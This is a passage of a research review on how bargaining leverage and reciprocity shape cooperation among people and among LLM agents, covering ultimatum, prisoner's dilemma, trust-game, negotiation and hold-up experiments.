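In an experiment published in 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured how many people cooperate conditionally. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6 overall. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so a careless or dishonest entry could cost money.

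About half of the students contributed more when the others contributed more. About 30% contributed nothing, whatever the others did. Most of the rest raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them.

The group played only once, so the conditional cooperators gained nothing by matching the others' contributions. Many people therefore reciprocate because they prefer to, and conditional cooperation is not always a way of using leverage. If people want to match what others do, this preference still does not protect a partner with nothing to contribute. It would protect such a partner if people responded to effort instead and poor partners did what they could.

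Punishment gives a group member leverage beyond withholding its own contribution. In 2010 Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace published a public-good experiment in which each player could pay to reduce another's income, but some players' punishments did more damage than others'. These unequal groups cooperated about as much as groups in which everyone's punishments were equally effective, when the average effectiveness was the same. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, but they punished more and earned more. Hauser and colleagues found that unequal incomes could reduce cooperation sharply, but in their study a rich player had little to fear from a poor partner's withdrawal, whereas every group in the punishment experiment contained somebody who could hurt a free rider.

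More leverage does not always change the other side's behaviour, however. In the power-to-take game, a proposer can take part of what the responder owns, and the responder can destroy its own property so that there is less to take. *Giving and Costless Retaliation in the Power-to-Take Game* tested the effect of letting proposers give as well as take, letting responders destroy the proposer's property, and doing both. Responders retaliated more severely under these changes, but proposers took significantly less only when both were made. With only one change, proposers either did not foresee the harsher retaliation or thought taking as much was worth the risk.

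In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested how people respond to extortion by having them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against computer programs, some of which used extortion strategies and some generous ones. A participant facing an extortioner could earn the most by cooperating fully. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents, as the theory predicts. But many people refused to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioner's even more. As a result, the generous programs earned more overall than the extortionate ones.

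These refusals were futile against a program with a fixed rule, but they would make sense as a habit learned among people, who sometimes back down. Two later experiments qualify the result. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played for much longer, and extortion earned more than generosity. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human volunteers played both sides. When the player who finished ahead received a bonus, extortioners kept extorting and their partners gave in. Without the bonus, the volunteers used generous strategies. The partners' resistance therefore worked only when the other player cared more about their own total than about beating them.

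### Bargaining with an AI counterpart

People have no need to be kind to a computer program for its own sake, so they would be expected to rely more on leverage and less on goodwill when bargaining with one. Fu and colleagues tested this prediction in Osaka in March 2026 with 78 participants, mostly undergraduates. Each played ten rounds of a bargaining game over 100 points, with a new partner and a randomly chosen role every round.

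The players take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model, but bargaining ends after the third offer, which the first player makes. Each refusal multiplies the value of a later agreement by 0.6 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. If players cared only about money, the first could demand everything in the last stage. It would therefore accept nothing below 60 in the second stage, and the second player would keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player at the start, so the first player should open by offering 16.

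The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 26. One group played against other people, and the other two played against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. In one AI group, the model's points were worth nothing to anyone. In the other, each participant's payment had a 50% chance of depending on what the model earned against a different participant, so beating the model could cost another person money. The researchers told participants that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, but left them to infer that their choices could affect someone else's.

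| | Human counterpart | AI whose points pay nobody | AI whose points may pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits, out of 130 human opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Negotiations that ended without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered other people, although the AI had the same power to refuse. Before the game, the two groups had similar expectations about opening offers, so different forecasts are less likely to explain the gap. A difference in goodwill seems a better explanation, but it accounts for only a small part of the offer. Even when the AI's points paid nobody, people offered more than twice the 16 points that theory predicts. They may have feared a refusal, and GPT-5.4 did refuse about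 16% of the offers it received.

Whether a low offer came from a person or the AI made no overall difference to whether people accepted it. They were much more willing to accept when the AI's points might go to a person. Refusing put less of their own money at risk in that condition, because half the time their payment did not depend on their own result, so if anything they should have refused more often. They probably accepted because they did not want to hurt somebody else. A firm that sends an AI agent to negotiate might therefore get better terms by making clear that a person will benefit. However, this result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats every decision as independent even though 26 people made about five such decisions each.

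GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 cases. When it refused a person's opening offer, it typically proposed to give that person 58 and keep 42, which by then was worth less than 17 to it. In 40 of its 41 refusals, it would have earned more by accepting the offer than by getting everything it then asked for. The same was true of all 18 refusals by people facing an AI whose points were not paid out to anyone. A person who does this may be angry about an unfair offer. The model may have been imitating that reaction, or it may have failed to work out how much delay would reduce its earnings. The refusals alone are not enough to tell which.

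Other experiments cited by Fu and colleagues had different results on some of these points. Borthakur and colleagues found in 2025 that people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Chen and Huang had human retailers negotiate with LLM suppliers in 2026, and the outcomes mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. The LLM suppliers got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

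### How far the results carry

The sums in these experiments are small, with a median of $10 in the ultimatum games that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected. Proposers' offers fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and the largest amounts relative to national income, and recipients refused less often when the amount was larger. The threat of an angry refusal may therefore give a recipient less leverage in a contract worth millions than in a laboratory.

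Experience has a similar effect. In the ultimatum games, people who had played before offered less than beginners. In Osaka, proposers lowered their offers over the ten rounds, and responders became more willing to accept unequal ones. Agents that negotiate thousands of times might go much further in this direction. However, an agent that keeps no memory between deals cannot learn from them in the same way, and GPT-5.4 kept none between rounds.

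Nearly all the participants were strangers to each other, and most were students. In 64% of the ultimatum results, most participants were economics or business students. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26% among Machiguenga men in Peru to 51% in a Japanese sample, but each study was small, and experimenters usually tested only one place in a country. Across the whole collection, regions differed in how responders behaved but not in what proposers offered.

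Experimenters also usually assign strong positions at random, which might make people reluctant to exploit them. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* tested economists' long-held belief that proposers offer less if they have earned their role, but could not reproduce the effect in three experiments with more than 1,250 participants. Random assignment therefore seems unlikely to explain the generosity in ultimatum games, although winning a quiz may not create the same sense of entitlement as spending years building a firm's position.

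AI agents may not share the norms behind these results. People refuse low offers partly out of anger, and they give to the powerless partly because they feel responsible or do not want to look mean. An LLM agent has learned from text written by people with these norms, but its owner can instruct it to ignore them. A buyer's agent with orders to accept any profitable price can formally reject an offer, just as a student in a laboratory can, but a seller who knows about those orders has no reason to fear that it will reject a profitable one.

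## Whether AI agents reciprocate in repeated games

Many people match what their partners do even when they gain nothing by it. Some LLM agents behave similarly in repeated games, but others mostly repeat their own last choice or defect no matter what their partner does. Most of the 2026 experiments described here gave both players the same payoffs, and therefore equal leverage. Such experiments can show whether agents reciprocate, but not whether a strong agent keeps cooperating with a weak one.

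### Measuring reciprocity

A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the agent and its partner each cooperate or defect. Researchers estimate how often the agent cooperates in the round after each outcome. The table gives invented figures for one agent over 100 rounds.

| Agent's last move | Partner's last move | Number of rounds | Chance that the agent cooperates next |
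|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 40 | 90% |
| Cooperated | Defected | 10 | 60% |
| Defected | Cooperated | 10 | 40% |
| Defected | Defected | 40 | 10% |

*Reciprocity* is how much an agent's chance of cooperating changes with its partner's last move when its own last move stays the same. In this example, a defection by the partner lowers that chance from 90% to 60% if the agent has just cooperated, and from 40% to 10% if it has just defected, so reciprocity is 30 percentage points. *Persistence* is how much the chance changes with the agent's own last move when its partner's stays the same. Here it is 50 points (90 minus 40, or 60 minus 10), so the agent's own last move matters more than its partner's.

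Comparing all the rounds after the partner cooperated with all the rounds after it defected overstates the agent's reciprocity. This agent cooperates 80% of the time after the partner cooperates and 20% after it defects, a difference of 60 percentage points, which is twice the true figure. Because the two players had usually made the same move in the previous round, the comparison counts part of the agent's habit of repeating its own moves as a response to the partner.

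The other comparison uses only rounds in which the players made different moves. The agent cooperates 40% of the time after it alone defected and 60% of the time after it alone cooperated, so it appears to reward the other player's defection. But the difference of −20 points is reciprocity minus persistence, the agent's tendency to repeat its own last move, so it doesn't show that the agent rewards defection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) warns against this mistake.

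A partner can withhold cooperation to influence an agent that reciprocates, but not one that only repeats its own earlier moves.

### Agents that follow their own last move

Han and colleagues had five commercial models play 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas, each against a copy of itself. Every game lasted ten rounds, and the agents had this information. Both players faced the same payoffs. The table gives the two measures in percentage points.

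| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 57.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | 74.9 |

All five models showed more persistence than reciprocity, though the difference was small in Claude. Four models cooperated more after their partner had cooperated, and Qwen cooperated slightly less.

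Some of this persistence probably comes from the instructions. The researchers told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and the measures pool games with both instructions. A model that always cooperated under one instruction and always defected under the other would have a persistence of 100 points, even if its last move had no influence on its next one. Qwen came fairly close to this pattern, but it unexpectedly cooperated more when told it was selfish, by at least 57 points at every payoff size. The partner's behaviour had limited influence, whether the persistence came from habit or from the instructions.

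The experiment mainly tested whether agents react to the size of the numbers. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same amount, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the incentives or the discount factor needed for cooperation, which depends only on ratios between payoff differences. Yet Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the ten scales, and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%. The other three models' rates varied by 8 to 19 percentage points. The same change in scale often raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others, and the size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt.

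This sensitivity makes leverage harder to study, because changing the payoffs to give one agent more leverage also changes the numbers in the prompt. An experimenter could mistake a reaction to the numbers for a reaction to the leverage. Repeating each condition at several payoff scales would help separate the two.

### Types of reciprocator

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. All the models played fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, and some also played one another. Affonso sorted the models into four types by how often they cooperated after each of the partner's two possible moves.

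| Type | Example | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The large differences between these models are informative, but the exact figures may overstate reciprocity because they depend only on the partner's last move, which is the first mistaken comparison described above. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, copies the agent's move from the previous round, so an agent that merely repeated its own moves would appear to reciprocate.

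The distinction between the first two types is also slight. GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro as a grudge-holder, even though GPT-4.1 cooperated after a smaller share of defections (1.5%, compared with 2.8%). Telling a grudge from ordinary retaliation would require checking what the agent does once its partner starts cooperating again. The most advanced models played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so small differences between them mean little. The reported trial counts are inconsistent too, since one part of the design is listed as having more trials than the whole dataset.

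An agent's type can change when its owner switches to a newer version. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A Client that has learned to deal with one Provider might face quite different behaviour after a software update.

In games where models had to divide something between them, their demands averaged between 32% and 51% of the total and were unrelated to how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that reliably keeps its word may still press for favourable terms.

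### Cooperation in the last round

The last round of a game with a known length partly tests whether an agent cooperates when its partner has no leverage, because the partner can no longer retaliate. In Affonso's cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and over 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

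Gemini's behaviour fits the view that cooperation requires leverage, while Claude's supports the rival view that an agent's dispositions can sustain it. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation in itself, but concedes that Claude may not be inclined to reason backwards from the final round. An agent that habitually repeats its previous move could also keep cooperating in that round.

Even if Claude was acting on a cooperative disposition, it might have been repaying cooperation it had already received, since its partners had been able to reward and punish it for nine rounds. A harder test would use a partner that never had anything to offer.

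### Generous and extortionate partners

An extortion strategy can win an unequal share without more leverage if the other side gives in. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether agents treat extortionate partners differently from generous ones. They used five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and payoffs that were the same for both sides. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programs, two extortionate and two generous.

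One measure was how much more an agent cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. Another was how much less likely it was to cooperate after its partner exploited it than after both had cooperated. The agent had cooperated in both situations, so a tendency to repeat its own last move cannot distort the second measure.

Ordinary instruction-tuned models often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, which Jung and colleagues call "passive compliance". Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to pursue immediate payoffs at the expense of later cooperation. Several of them reciprocated more when briefly reminded to maximise their total payoff over all rounds. These models evidently could reciprocate, but did not always consider later rounds unless prompted.

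Full cooperation earns the most against an extortioner whose rule never changes, so passive compliance is not always a mistake. Jung and colleagues judge models against human behaviour, and people often resist even this kind of extortioner. A model that complies can therefore score badly on their test while earning more than a person who resists.

### Four ways to sustain cooperation

If agents do not cooperate reliably on their own, the rules of the game can make cooperation more attractive. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms for doing this.

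- **Repetition.** The same agents play again and again and remember what the others did.
- **Reputation.** Each agent meets a new, randomly chosen partner every round and sees a record of that partner's past games. In a second version, the record also covers the games of the partner's previous partners.
- **Mediator.** Agents can let a third party choose for them. The mediator announces in advance what it will do, depending on who delegates.
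- **Contract.** Agents agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The earlier dilemma between the Provider and the Client shows how the last two work. Each gets 50 if both keep their word and 20 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 80 and the other gets 0. Suppose a mediator keeps the agreement for both if both delegate to it, but cheats for anyone who delegates alone. If the Client delegates, the Provider gets 50 by delegating too and at most 20 by acting for itself. If the Client does not delegate, the mediator cheats for the Provider, which is the Provider's best choice. The Provider is therefore never worse off by delegating.

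If a contract makes anyone who cheats pay the other side 35, honesty becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Cheating an honest partner then earns 45 instead of 80, less than the 50 from honesty. Staying honest with a partner who cheats earns 35 instead of 0, more than the 20 from cheating as well.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that, under each of the four mechanisms, self-interested players can in theory sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, further rounds must also be likely enough, and the proof for reputation requires the fuller record. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual cheating remains an equilibrium.

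### What the mechanisms achieved

The experiment used six models, all from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points, ran nearly every combination of models three times and collected over 50,000 decisions. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents then voted on which one to use.

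The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public-goods game, three players can contribute to a common pot. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. Their combined payoff is highest when both choose 5, but either can gain by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

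Repetition and reputation games continued after each round with a stated probability of 80%, which acts as a discount factor of 0.8. If players never forgive a defection, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game. Since 0.8 is well above these thresholds, cooperation could be sustained in all four games.

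The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved on average. Zero is what they would get if everyone defected, and 100% if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
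| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Contracts raised cooperation most on average, and their advantage was largest in the public-goods game. In that game, an agent that withholds its contribution to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else, whereas a contract can penalize only the free rider.

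Results with mediators depended more on which model was playing. The two Gemini versions and Claude achieved 85% to 87% of the possible gain with a mediator, but GPT-4o achieved only 24%. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts also redistributed the gains, sometimes drastically. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, which was possible because other agents paid it, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public-goods game, Claude earned about 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed, while Qwen earned about 1.78. The estimate for Claude is very uncertain, with an error of about 0.6 points either way. All players had the same payoffs, so differences in leverage cannot explain this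 result. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent can lose by accepting a poor contract even when the group gains.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The average gain rose to at least 99% under repetition, mediators and contracts, as the models that played badly disappeared. Without a mechanism, it fell to 2%, because the more cooperative models disappeared instead. The incentive to choose a profitable agent can support or undermine cooperation, depending on the rules under which agents interact. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

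### Why reputation did little

In theory, reputation should protect agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. The proof by Tewolde and colleagues relies on a rule that labels each agent good or bad. Every agent starts as good and becomes bad if it defects against a good partner, but not if it defects against a bad one. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

To apply this rule, an agent has to know whether a partner that cheated in the past was exploiting a good agent or punishing a bad one. The fuller record should therefore help, but the models did slightly worse with it. Agents saw only the last three rounds, which may not have been enough to work out the labels, and the proof assumes an unlimited record. Even with a limited record, however, the theory allows cooperation in a weaker kind of equilibrium if the record is long enough, so short records alone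 do not explain the poor results.

The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. When a partner had defected in the last round, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. So agents had little to gain from a good record, and a single defection could set off a long series of others.

In the first round under reputation, before any model had a record, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Later partners saw those defections in the models' records. Because partners changed every round, a few defectors could reduce cooperation throughout the population, whereas under repetition they affected only their own games.

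The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, although such text is weak evidence of what causes a decision. When a second model classified the reasoning, uncertainty about the other players came up in 58% of decisions under reputation. Reciprocity never came up under reputation, but occasionally did under repetition.

Changes to the settings had effects that theory does not predict. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, agents cooperated about 54% of the time when the chance of another round was 70%, but 32% when it was 90%, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Agents also cooperated most with the shortest record, which covered two rounds. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, and cite *The Memory Curse* (2026), in which Liu and colleagues link longer recall to a loss of cooperative intent.

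The models did well with reputation in another game, the stag hunt, where an agent has no reason to defect against a partner that cooperates. With the simpler record they averaged 4.96 points out of 5, more than under any other mechanism, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism. They could evidently coordinate with changing partners when no one was tempted to cheat, but had difficulty when a good reputation required giving up an immediate gain.

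This result weakens one protection for a weak Client, which is that other Clients may refuse to deal with a Provider known to cheat. This protection works only if Clients distinguish cheats from honest partners and reward the honest ones. The models in this experiment often failed to do so, at least when they had to interpret the records themselves. A platform that worked out the labels and told agents whom to trust might get better results, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test this.

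### Unequal positions

The trust game is the only one of the four *CoopEval* games in which the players have different roles. If the first player invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. If the first does not invest, each gets 4, unless the second offers to share anyway, in which case the first gets 6 and the second 2. The second player therefore earns more in any round by not sharing, whatever the first does. The first does better to invest only if it expects the second to share, and its leverage is that it can stop investing.

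Agents achieved 89% of the possible gain in this game under repetition, more than with contracts or mediators. The average payoff is 10 whenever the first player invests, whether the second shares the returns or keeps them, so the 89% shows how often first players invested. It does not directly measure how often second players repaid them, so it is not enough to show that the threat to stop investing works well between unequal players. Tewolde and colleagues plot the payoffs for each role separately for every pairing of models, and these are better evidence about repayment.

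The different positions made contracts harder to write. In the trust game, Claude proposed contracts that made cooperation stable 83% of the time, while the other models did so only 50% to 67% of the time. In the public-goods game, 94% of all proposals made contributing the best choice whatever the others did.

A direct test of leverage could use the earlier example, in which the Provider gets 10 by cheating an honest Client and 9 by cooperating, and vary what the Provider gets when both cheat. With a discount factor of 0.8, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to deter cheating if this payoff is 5 or 8, but not if it is 8.9. A Provider that responded to leverage would stop cooperating in the last case, whereas one that followed a habit or a general instruction to be cooperative would behave the same way in all three. Because 8 and 8.9 are so close, a large change in behavior between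 them would be less likely to be a reaction to the numbers themselves.

Mediators and contracts would not help every weak Client. If the Provider gets 9 from both mutual cheating and mutual cooperation, it gains nothing by delegating to a mediator that makes both sides cooperate. A contract could still work if the Client has money. For example, the contract could require a side that cheats to pay the other 2, and the Client to pay the Provider 0.2 for cooperating. Mutual cooperation would then give the Provider 9.2 and the Client 4.8, compared with 9 and 1 when both cheat.

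## Whether AI agents respond to leverage in negotiation

Two experiments varied how much leverage LLM agents had in a negotiation. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Rationalis?* that the price of a house barely depended on which side had more leverage. Liang and Xu (2026) found in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that the more patient side got a larger share of the profit from a supply contract. These results conflict less than they seem to, and the remaining difference probably comes from how each experiment gave the agents leverage.

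### Strong and weak parties in a house sale

Shah and colleagues used a house-sale negotiation that other researchers had run with people. The seller asks $240,000 but will accept $225,000, and the buyer can pay up to $235,000, so the surplus is $10,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides 100 times. People had settled at a median price of $230,000, the middle of the range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus. The other two models settled at $226,300 and $228,500.

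The researchers then rewrote the instructions to put one or both parties in a strong or weak bargaining position. A strong seller read that its house was in very high demand and that it did not need to sell quickly. A weak buyer read that it had young children and no other house in mind. The table gives the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when only one party's position changed and the agents also had details of the house and recent sales nearby.

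| Model | Strong seller | Weak buyer | Strong buyer | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 233.8 | 230.0 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 226.3 | 233.8 | 235.0 | 235.0 |

If the models responded to leverage, prices would be higher in the first two columns than in the last two. GPT-4.1-mini's prices were higher by about $1,900 on average, GPT-o4-mini's were about $5,000 lower, and those of GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini did not change. Without the details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano's prices were about $2,000 higher in the first two columns and GPT-4o-mini's were about $1,250 lower, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-o4-mini settled at $225,000 in every case.

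The models' concessions did not consistently follow their leverage either. As a buyer, GPT-o4-mini conceded fastest when it was in the strong position. When GPT-4.1-nano had the details of the house, it held firmer in the strong position, but without those details it held firmer in the weak one.

The buyers' instructions partly explain their opening bids of $225,000, which Shah and colleagues treat as a sign that the models ignore leverage. Strong and weak buyers had the same target price of $225,000, exactly the seller's minimum, and the same limit of $235,000. A buyer that opened at $225,000 was therefore also following its instructions.

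### Announced patience in a supply contract

In Liang and Xu's experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. The full study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including a core set of 2,160 in which each model played against itself.

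Every round of delay multiplied each side's payoff by its discount factor. Both agents knew both discount factors and the formula for applying them. The table compares the buyer's average share of the profit with its equilibrium share.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share, LLM agents | Buyer's share, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 70.9% | 91.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.5% | 51.3% |
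| 0.7 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.2% | 13.1% |

The split moved in the direction that Rubinstein's model predicts, but by much less. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share but made almost no difference. The agents responded only when one side was far more impatient than the other, and even then they stayed closer to an even split than the model predicts.

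Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, which is about 14% of the total variation. Four features of the design (patience, the buyer's type, who proposes first and the model's capability tier) together explain about 15% of the total. The rest includes chance differences between runs and differences between providers, which the calculation leaves out. Patience clearly affected the average share, but it would poorly predict the result of a single negotiation, because the buyer's share had a standard deviation of 30 to 37 percentage points at any one patience setting.

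### Why the results differ

Other experiments count against the simple explanation that models respond to numbers and ignore words. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared a countdown of the time left with a brief reminder, at every turn, to act with urgency. Agents closed more deals with the verbal reminder than with the countdown, and the fewest when they were told the deadline only once.

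Models also react to words that they would do better to ignore. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a simulated counterpart. The counterpart's messages contained informative hints about its attitude in some versions and none in others. The messages never affected the price it offered or whether it accepted, but every model obtained less surplus, by roughly 1 to 6 percentage points, when they contained hints. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much.

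It probably matters more whether leverage changes the agents' payoffs and whether both sides know about it. In the supply contract, delay cost each side a stated fraction of its profit, and each knew the other's cost, so the experiment tested whether a model could use leverage that the experimenters had spelled out. In the house sale, the weak buyer's children changed neither its price limit nor its target, and the seller did not know about them unless the buyer mentioned them, so the experiment tested whether a model would infer leverage from a story and act on it.

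Zhang and colleagues tested how much agents gain from being told the counterpart's reservation value, urgency and attitude, which they normally had to infer from its prices and messages. With all three revealed, Grok 4.20 closed the whole gap between its usual result and that of a near-optimal policy. Claude Opus 4.6 closed about 71% of its gap, but GPT-4o-mini closed only about 2%. Knowing the reservation value may account for most of the improvement, so the test does not isolate the effect of disclosing urgency. Liang and Xu always disclosed patience to both sides, so their results do not cover the common case in which a firm hides how impatient it is.

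The age of the models cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4o-mini took part in both experiments. In the house sale, its price was $225,000 in nearly every scenario. But in the supply contract, patience also shifted the split among the least capable tier of models, which includes GPT-4o-mini.

Under the outside option principle, an alternative worse than the expected deal does not affect the price. This partly justifies the models' behaviour in the house sale. Shah and colleagues' strong seller had another serious prospective buyer, but the seller's minimum stayed at $225,000, so that buyer was presumably worth no more than that to the seller. Equally patient parties would settle at $230,000 with or without the other buyer. But the researchers changed time pressure together with the alternatives, and a party in a hurry should get a worse deal. The principle also does not justify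 settling at one end of the range every time.

A clearer test would give the seller a firm rival offer of $228,000 in one version and $233,000 in another. Only the $233,000 offer should change the price. The studies by Liang and Xu and by Zhang and colleagues can't provide this test because they set all outside options to zero.

### Newer models and the power to set the price

Much newer models can respond to leverage almost perfectly when a game is short and its rules are explicit. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the *hold-up problem*. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else wants the product.

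If the price is set after the seller has spent the $8,000 adapting the product, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller will do better to accept than to get nothing. A seller that foresees this will not adapt the product, and the two miss out on a net gain of $4,000. The seller has leverage while it can still refuse to invest, but loses it once it has spent the money.

Contracts can restore this leverage, but only if the buyer cannot get around them. The table shows the share of pairs in which the seller adapted the product. The figures for people come from an experiment that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011.

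| Terms | Theory | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer names the price | 0% | 41.5% | 0% |
| The sale takes place at $15,000 in any case | 0% | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000, and otherwise there is no sale | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer another price | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

The largest difference is in the last row. The buyer's option to purchase at $15,000 gives the seller no real protection, because the buyer can let it lapse and offer $1,000. Many human sellers invested anyway. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract price acted as a benchmark for what each party felt entitled to. The AI sellers never relied on such a benchmark, and they were right not to, because when Yao and colleagues asked the AI buyers what they would offer for an adapted product worth $22,000, none offered more than $1,000.

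Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change these decisions. The models might still have been repeating a textbook answer, so the researchers changed the numbers so that adapting the product was no longer profitable, even with a binding option. No seller that reached the decision adapted it.

In another part of the study, the agents were buyers deciding whether to invest, and a program was the seller. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol invested only when they could set the price, and chose the best level in all 768 decisions. Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, nearly always saw that they should not invest when the program set the price. But they misused the power to set it themselves, evidently without noticing the leverage it gave them. Luna gave up an average of 88.9 out of a possible 137.0, mostly by offering the program far more than it would have accepted.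 Telling the models how the program would react reduced Luna's loss to 37.2 and Haiku's from 31.8 to 5.1.

The large models also behaved differently from GPT-5.4, which refused unequal offers from people in Osaka even when refusing cost it money. But the hold-up game is easier to solve, because the seller only has to foresee one final offer, so this difference does not prove that newer models bargain more ruthlessly in general.

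### Unequal results from equal positions

Models in the same bargaining position can get very different results. Liang and Xu paired the most advanced model from each of three providers with itself and with the other two. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit, averaged over the same patience settings for every pair.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
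| **GPT-5.2** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
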